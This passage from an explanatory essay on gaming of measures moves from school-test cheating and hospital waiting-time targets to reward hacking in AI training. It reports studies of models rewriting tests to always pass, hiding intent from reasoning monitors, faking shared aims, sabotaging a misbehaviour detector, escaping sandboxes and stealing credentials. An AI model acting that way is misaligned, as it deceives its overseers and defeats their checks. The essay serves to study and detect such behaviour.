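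In 2002 the school district let the researchers test their predictions of cheating by retesting more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the original test. Some had large gains and unusual answer patterns, some had large gains but ordinary answers, and others were chosen at random. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classrooms, while the other two groups kept most of their gains. The classrooms with large gains but ordinary answers are an important comparison because exceptional scores tend to fall on a retest even without cheating. The method may work less well once teachers understand it, since they could change answers to different questions for each pupil.

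### Gaming that hospital audits missed

Audits are best at finding false records, and people can often game a target without falsifying anything. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how English hospitals responded after 2001, when the government began publishing star ratings that depended heavily on waiting times. Managers of badly rated hospitals could lose their jobs. The reported share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004.

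The National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine hospital trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. But such audits were occasional, and much of the gaming left the records accurate. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside because the four-hour clock started only when patients came in. When the government measured emergency waits during a week it had announced in advance, hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations.

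An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for first appointments by delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Its incident forms recorded 25 patients who lost their sight over two years because of the delays, and the true number was probably higher. An auditor who checked every first appointment would have found nothing wrong. Bevan and Hood accept that some of the improvement in waiting times was real, but nobody could tell how much from the reported figures.

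Choosing the measurement week at random would have prevented the temporary staffing, but helping the Bristol patients would have required measuring follow-up appointments as well.

### Four ways to make a measure less predictable

Manheim lists four ways to hinder people who would otherwise tailor their behaviour to a known measure.

| Method | How it hinders gaming | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | People can't prepare for a measure they don't know | People infer the measure from who gets rewarded, or insiders reveal it |
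| Randomisation | Effort spent gaming one measure may earn nothing | Rewards depend partly on luck and match the goal less closely |
| Diversification | People have to game several measures at once | The designer has to look for loopholes in every measure |
| Specification after the fact | The designer can drop a measure that people have gamed | Feedback comes late, and the designer can favour particular people |

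Secrecy works only if people understand the goal without knowing the measure, since otherwise the rewards will seem arbitrary. Secrecy is also hard to maintain when people can see the data being collected, as pupils can when they sit a test. Managers whose own performance depends on the results have a reason to leak the details. Diversifying the measures fails if they all share a weakness. For example, testing pupils in more subjects takes up teaching time and doesn't stop a school from cheating on all the tests.

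Choosing the measure after the work is done is the easiest method to abuse, because whoever chooses it already knows who will benefit. Manheim suggests leaving only part of the measure open, such as the weights, and giving the decision to someone with no stake in it. The designer could also announce in advance that the choice will be made by a random draw after the work is done, which keeps the result unpredictable but fixes the procedure. If different groups are randomly assigned different measures, the designer can later see which worked best.

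### When hidden criteria help

Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer (2018) analysed when an employer should keep workers uncertain about how they will be rewarded. In their model, the employer needs a worker to do two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier.

Suppose the worker has 40 hours, and an hour earns 10 points on task A or 9 points on task B. If pay depends on the average of the two totals, an hour on A adds 5 points and an hour on B adds 4.5, so the worker ignores B. Now suppose a coin toss after the work is finished decides which task counts. Spending every hour on A would earn 400 points or nothing. A worker who doesn't mind risk would still do so, because that gives the highest average, 200 points. A worker who dislikes risk would rather do some of each. If the worker's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of pay, the best choice is 20 hours on each task,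 which earns either 200 or 180 points. The employer gets balanced effort without knowing which task was easier.

The coin toss makes pay riskier even for a worker who divides the time evenly. Basing pay on one total instead of the average of both doubles the variance that measurement error adds to pay, if the two errors are independent and equally large. The worker may want higher pay to accept this risk. Ederer and colleagues conclude that hidden criteria are more likely to be worthwhile when the employer strongly needs both tasks, the worker has only a weak preference between them and a significant dislike of risk, and the measurement errors are small or highly correlated.

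The model also assumes that every worker is equally uninformed. If a few people learn the criteria from a friend in the personnel department, secrecy gives them an advantage that publishing the criteria would remove. People may also reasonably object to losing a bonus or a loan under a rule they were never shown, and a public authority may have a legal duty to explain its decisions. A random draw with published odds leaves nothing to leak beforehand, but some people will still find it unfair.

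### Score inflation and changing the exam

Exams normally combine secrecy with change, since pupils don't see the questions beforehand and the questions differ each year. This protection is limited because the types of question often stay the same. Scores can then rise by more than pupils' knowledge of the subject, which is called score inflation.

In 1991 Daniel Koretz and colleagues described an American school district that had replaced its standardised mathematics test. In the first year of the new test, average scores among third-grade pupils (aged eight or nine) fell by about half a school year. Over the next few years they recovered completely. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who scored about half a school year below the level pupils had reached when that test counted. Teachers seemed to have moved their preparation from one test to the other, and the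 recovery gave a misleading impression of progress.

Test designers need to keep exams similar to compare scores from different years. *Pay for Percentile*, by Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal (2012), proposes an incentive scheme for teachers that doesn't need such comparisons. It compares each pupil with pupils at other schools who started the year at the same level, and pays the teacher according to the share of them that the pupil outscores. If 200 pupils elsewhere had the same score last year and a teacher's pupil now beats 130 of them, the teacher earns 65% of the maximum bonus for that pupil. A harder exam lowers everyone's score but does not by itself change the average rank, so the designers can use new questions and formats every year. Teachers then have less reason to drill pupils on old papers. Because the scheme compares pupils who started at the same level, teachers of weak pupils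 can earn as much as teachers of strong ones.

Trials of the scheme have had mixed results. In an experiment with 216 schools in western China, teachers paid this way raised achievement more than teachers paid for their class's average score or average gain. In Tanzania, a simpler bonus for each pupil who reached a set standard worked at least as well. Neither result shows how well the scheme would work over many years of coaching. The scheme also doesn't stop teachers from altering answers, which would raise a pupil's rank as easily as a score.

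Ranks also can't show whether pupils as a whole are learning more. If every pupil in a country learned less than the year before, the average pupil would still outscore half of the comparison group. Neal therefore argues for two separate tests. The test that determines teachers' pay should be hard to predict, and the test that tracks progress should stay comparable from year to year and have no consequences for teachers. One exam can't serve both purposes well, because keeping it similar each year makes scores comparable but also makes it easier to rehearse for. The progress test can be cheap, since a random sample of pupils is enough to estimate an average.

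Koretz and Anton Béguin (2010) suggest estimating inflation within the main exam by including some questions that differ from those in past papers. Suppose that over three years the share of correct answers rises from 60% to 72% on familiar types of question, but only from 60% to 64% on unfamiliar ones. About two-thirds of the gain on the familiar questions would appear to be inflation. The designers would have to keep replacing the unfamiliar questions, since teachers would soon prepare pupils for those too.

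Pupils may not try hard on a test without consequences, though this matters less for tracking progress if their effort stays about the same from year to year. Officials would also have to avoid using the results to rank or reward individual schools, because that would give teachers a reason to prepare pupils for this test too.

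## Monitoring a proxy in use and repairing it

Neal's advice to pay teachers by one test and track progress with another also applies to AI training. Developers train the policy on the proxy and monitor it with a trusted check that has no effect on the reward. If the two scores diverge, they stop the run, repair the proxy and retest it before continuing.

### Plotting a trusted check beside the proxy

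Developers should plot both scores on one graph, because the reward can rise while the policy gets worse. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model earned rewards for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Within about 260 steps, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% while the reward kept rising.

An average trusted score can also hide damage. In another study in the survey, three models that learned from their own majority answers lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained only 0.7%. Yet their average accuracy held steady or rose, presumably because they became more consistent on the problems they could already solve. Breaking down the trusted score by task type makes such losses easier to see.

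The developers should also decide in advance how large a gap will stop the run, since a team that has already paid for weeks of training can easily find reasons to excuse a large gap. The limit has to allow for chance. Suppose they run the trusted check on 200 answers at a time. At the start, the proxy wrongly passes 7% of all answers and wrongly fails 2%, so its pass rate is 5 points too high. The gap measured in each check has a standard error of about 2.1 points. If the developers stop the run whenever the measured gap reaches 8 points, ten checks have about a 55% chance of raising at least one false alarm. With a limit of 10 points, the chance is about 8%.

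*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* combines the gap with a second signal, the share of high-scoring answers that use a particular trick. The researchers could measure both exactly because they had planted the judges' biases. They dated the start of gaming to the first step at which both smoothed signals passed preset thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds on each of the six runs in which gaming occurred. The choice of thresholds shifted the estimated start by at most 46 steps in five runs but by 142 in the sixth.

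In all but one of these runs, use of the trick rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps, so a team that ran its trusted check every 200 steps could miss most of the rise. Letting a run continue can leave the model worse than when it started. Training with a judge that favoured self-praise lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4.

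### How many answers to review

Outside such an experiment, nobody knows the trick in advance, so someone has to read a sample of the policy's answers. If the policy cheats in a share c of its answers, the chance that n random answers include at least one case is

1 − (1 − c)^n.

If 2% of answers cheat, a reviewer who recognises every case needs to read 149 randomly chosen answers to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the reviewer recognises only 70% of cases, the number rises to 213. Finding no cheating in 150 answers therefore suggests a rate below about 2%. A run of 500 steps with 256 answers per step produces 128,000 answers, so a rate near 2% could still mean about 2,560 undeserved rewards.

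Finding a cheat takes less reading if the developers review high-scoring answers. If 20% of answers pass and 2% of all answers are successful cheats, then 10% of passing answers are cheats, and reading 29 passing answers gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one. The developers should still read some random answers, because a policy's failed attempts to cheat earn low scores and can be the first warning. Detecting a change in the cheating rate takes far more reading than finding a single cheat. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, they would need about 1,140 random answers at each of the two times.

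Sometimes the score itself reveals cheating. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes agents that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. A pass-or-fail reward can't reveal cheating this way, because a successful cheat gets the same score as a legitimate pass.

### Repairing the proxy and returning to an earlier policy

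Once the developers know how the policy earned its undeserved rewards, they can patch the test or retrain the grader. They need to measure both error rates again on the current policy's answers, since the repaired test or grader may reject legitimate ones. Resuming training from the latest version of the policy is risky, because it may have learned behavior that will persist after the fault is fixed. The developers can instead go back to a version saved before the trick became common.

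According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia (2026), Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 and rolled back three days of training. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and reviewed all the environments. It found faults such as reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings in more than 10% of those in use.

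Environments need to be checked during a training run as well as before it. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a project that trained groups of agents with collective rewards. The team audited its environments before training, then kept auditing them using the agents' attempts, and made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code. One public environment revealed the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another left reference solutions where the agents could find them. Others contained tasks that nobody could solve as intended, including some with blank instructions.

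Cheating can also pass from one model to another through training data. Developers often train a new model to imitate an older model's answers before reinforcement learning begins. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which only 1.2% of those answers contained cheating. Two of the six models trained on them began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true scores collapsed. Selecting the answers by true reward instead of proxy reward removed the inherited cheating. A team that repairs its proxy but reuses answers from the faulty run may therefore bring the problem back.

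### How well detectors work

Automatic detectors can read far more than people can, but their flags are unreliable when cheating is rare, just as a verifier's passes are unreliable when correct answers are rare. If 2% of attempts are cheats, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of honest attempts, 73% of its flags will be wrong.

When there are too many records to read carefully, a filter that takes little compute can select which ones get a closer review. Anthropic did this after learning that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found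 the four incidents already known and no others as severe. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it left out a set of tests that also had internet access.

Detectors can do better when they compare several attempts. Gupta and Joshi report that Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian tested a language model on detecting artificial examples of cheating by coding agents. Its macro-F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it could compare ten attempts. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases caught, and macro-F1 averages it over categories; a perfect score is 1. The detector still scored only 0 to 0.4 on semantic hacks, which depend on what the code means. Comparison would also be less useful once most attempts use the same trick.

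A detector can also follow a whole training run. The experiments with planted judge biases included an auditing agent that reads the training step, prompt, answer and score, but doesn't see the judge. It can therefore look for tricks that the judge misses, without being given a list of them. It flagged all six runs in which gaming occurred. This is promising, but each run had one planted bias, and all used the same 4-billion-parameter model as the policy.

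Many models reason in writing before they act, and a second model can read this reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that such a monitor can flag cheating effectively, partly because the models often state their plans openly, as in "Let's hack".

### Cheating that retreats and returns

Signals inside a model may reveal cheating even when its text does not. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied these signals by training two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could rewrite the tests, though the researchers never suggested it.

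The models' behavior went through three phases. In roughly the first ten steps, they often rewrote the tests, but their own programs usually failed the new checks. They then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly until about step 25, with little success. After that, they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with statements that always passed, and cheating became dominant. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

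A lack of rewards for honest solutions seems to have caused the return to cheating. On easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them honestly, while the smaller model, which solved fewer, went back to cheating. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, both models returned to cheating sooner. A fall in cheating is therefore weak evidence that the problem has gone away, especially if the policy still fails most of its tasks.

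To find an internal signal, the researchers wrote pairs of everyday sentences that were alike except that one described taking an illegitimate shortcut. They averaged the difference in the model's activations between the two sentences over 60 pairs to get a direction for "shortcut". The signal for any attempt is how far its activations lie along that direction. A randomly chosen cheating attempt had a stronger signal than a randomly chosen honest one 97% of the time. For unrelated directions, such as formality, the figure was 51–57%. Directions for deception and for awareness of being tested were less closely associated with cheating.

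Wu and Tang then used the signal in training. One version of their method changes the reward to

reward − 2 × max(z, 0),

where z is how many standard deviations the attempt's signal lies above the average for its group. According to Gupta and Joshi, the method reduced the larger model's cheating rate from 99.9% to 24.9%. The share of problems it solved when it could not edit the tests rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the signal only while the model wrote its answers left the cheating rate at 72.3%.

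The formula suggests that the penalty should start early. If all cheating attempts have the same signal, each loses 6 points when one attempt in ten cheats, but only 0.67 when nine in ten do, because cheating is then close to the group's average. The experiment covers only one exploit, and Wu and Tang acknowledge that removing permission to edit the tests would be simpler.

### When a detector becomes part of the reward

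Subtracting a penalty for detected cheating from a proxy creates a new proxy that includes the detector's errors. Suppose a policy has two ways to cheat, and a detector always catches the first and never catches the second. If the policy initially uses the first method for 90% of its cheating, the detector catches 90% of the cheating. Training with the penalty discourages the first method but still rewards the second. Eventually the policy may cheat only by the second method, and the detector will catch none of it.

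Discarding flagged attempts instead of penalising them has the same weakness, because undetected ones still earn rewards. OpenAI found a version of this problem when it penalised models for the intentions they expressed in their written reasoning. Most of the misbehaviour continued, and the models learned to hide their intent. OpenAI therefore recommends against strong optimisation pressure on this reasoning, so that it remains useful for monitoring.

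A penalty can still be worthwhile if it removes more cheating than it hides. To find out whether it does, developers need another check that is not part of the reward. If they instead use a detector only to find loopholes, and then close them, training creates much less pressure to evade the detector, because evasion does not directly increase the policy's reward.

### How often current models exploit loopholes

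In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. The lowest rates in its announcement were 0.7% to 9.5%, all for models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Gray Swan, 2026). Press reports give a wider range across 25 scenarios, with the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg listing rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, and xAI's Grok 4.7 did so 50.9% of the time. The announcement doesn't mention GPT-6.2 Astra, which may explain why the lowest figures differ slightly. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot that anyone can download were among the worst. Gray Swan also does private testing for AI developers, but says it pays for its public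 tests itself and controls the reporting.

The differences are large enough to matter to someone choosing a model, but the rates depend on the scenarios. In Thaman's test of 13 models earlier in the year, they ranged from 0% to 22.3%. An average can also hide where the cheating happens. If every scenario counts equally, a model that cheats every time in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others has the same 4% rate as a model that cheats in 4% of its attempts at each scenario.

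A low rate of cheating isn't enough to tell us why a model behaved well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite the example of a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, a model might avoid cheating because it is trying to do the task or because it expects someone to check. These two motives could lead to very different behaviour when nobody is checking.

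The test also does not predict what further training would do. A model that cheats in 0.8% of its attempts already produces enough examples for reinforcement learning to make cheating more common, if cheating earns more reward than honest work.

### What training on flawed rewards can do

A model that learns to cheat on one task may also misbehave in other ways. In November 2025 Anthropic published an experiment with a model that had so far been trained only on general text. The researchers gave it hints about how to cheat, then trained it in real programming environments from the company's own work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* quotes Anthropic as saying that other bad behaviour appeared "at the exact point the model learned to reward hack". The model considered malicious goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked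 it to help with the code for their safety study, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour.

After ordinary training on human preferences, the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Changing the instructions during the original training worked better. The model misbehaved much less elsewhere when the prompt allowed cheating, and more when the prompt strictly forbade it. The proposed explanation is that a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn to associate cheating with deception and sabotage.

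Researchers call this inoculation prompting. It limits the wider effects of cheating but doesn't repair the proxy, so the model can still learn to cheat instead of doing the task. Anthropic says it uses the technique when training Claude in case it fails to detect some cheating.

Teaching a model beforehand that cheating is acceptable may not work as well. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this by training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then practised on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests that it could pass by cheating. The documents did not prevent the broader misbehaviour.

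A second Anthropic experiment, from August 2026, found narrower effects. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew could be cheated. In simulated security tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials, and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks.

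But Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader, or when misbehaviour would not earn a high reward. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek rewards beyond the current task. The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that it refused to help ordinary users with terrorist plots, but could do such things when the prompt said it was being graded and the environment had a visible grader.

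It is uncertain why the results differ, because the two experiments used different models and environments, and only the published account of the first mentions hints. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the context given to a model affects what it learns. In earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues, training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in general, but not when the user had asked for the code for a security class. Hacker-Opus may similarly have treated cheating as part of passing its training. This explanation is speculative, and the contrast between the experiments is limited, since the first model's misbehaviour also depended on the setting after training on human preferences.

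Both experiments deliberately exposed a model to a lot of cheating, so they don't show how much harm a few remaining loopholes would cause. Qi and colleagues conclude only tentatively that reward hacking contributed to recent security incidents. They also warn that it would be very hard to tell from ordinary tests of behaviour that anything was wrong with Hacker-Opus. A developer who suspects that a training run rewarded cheating should therefore include tests with a visible grader and a harmful way to earn a high score.
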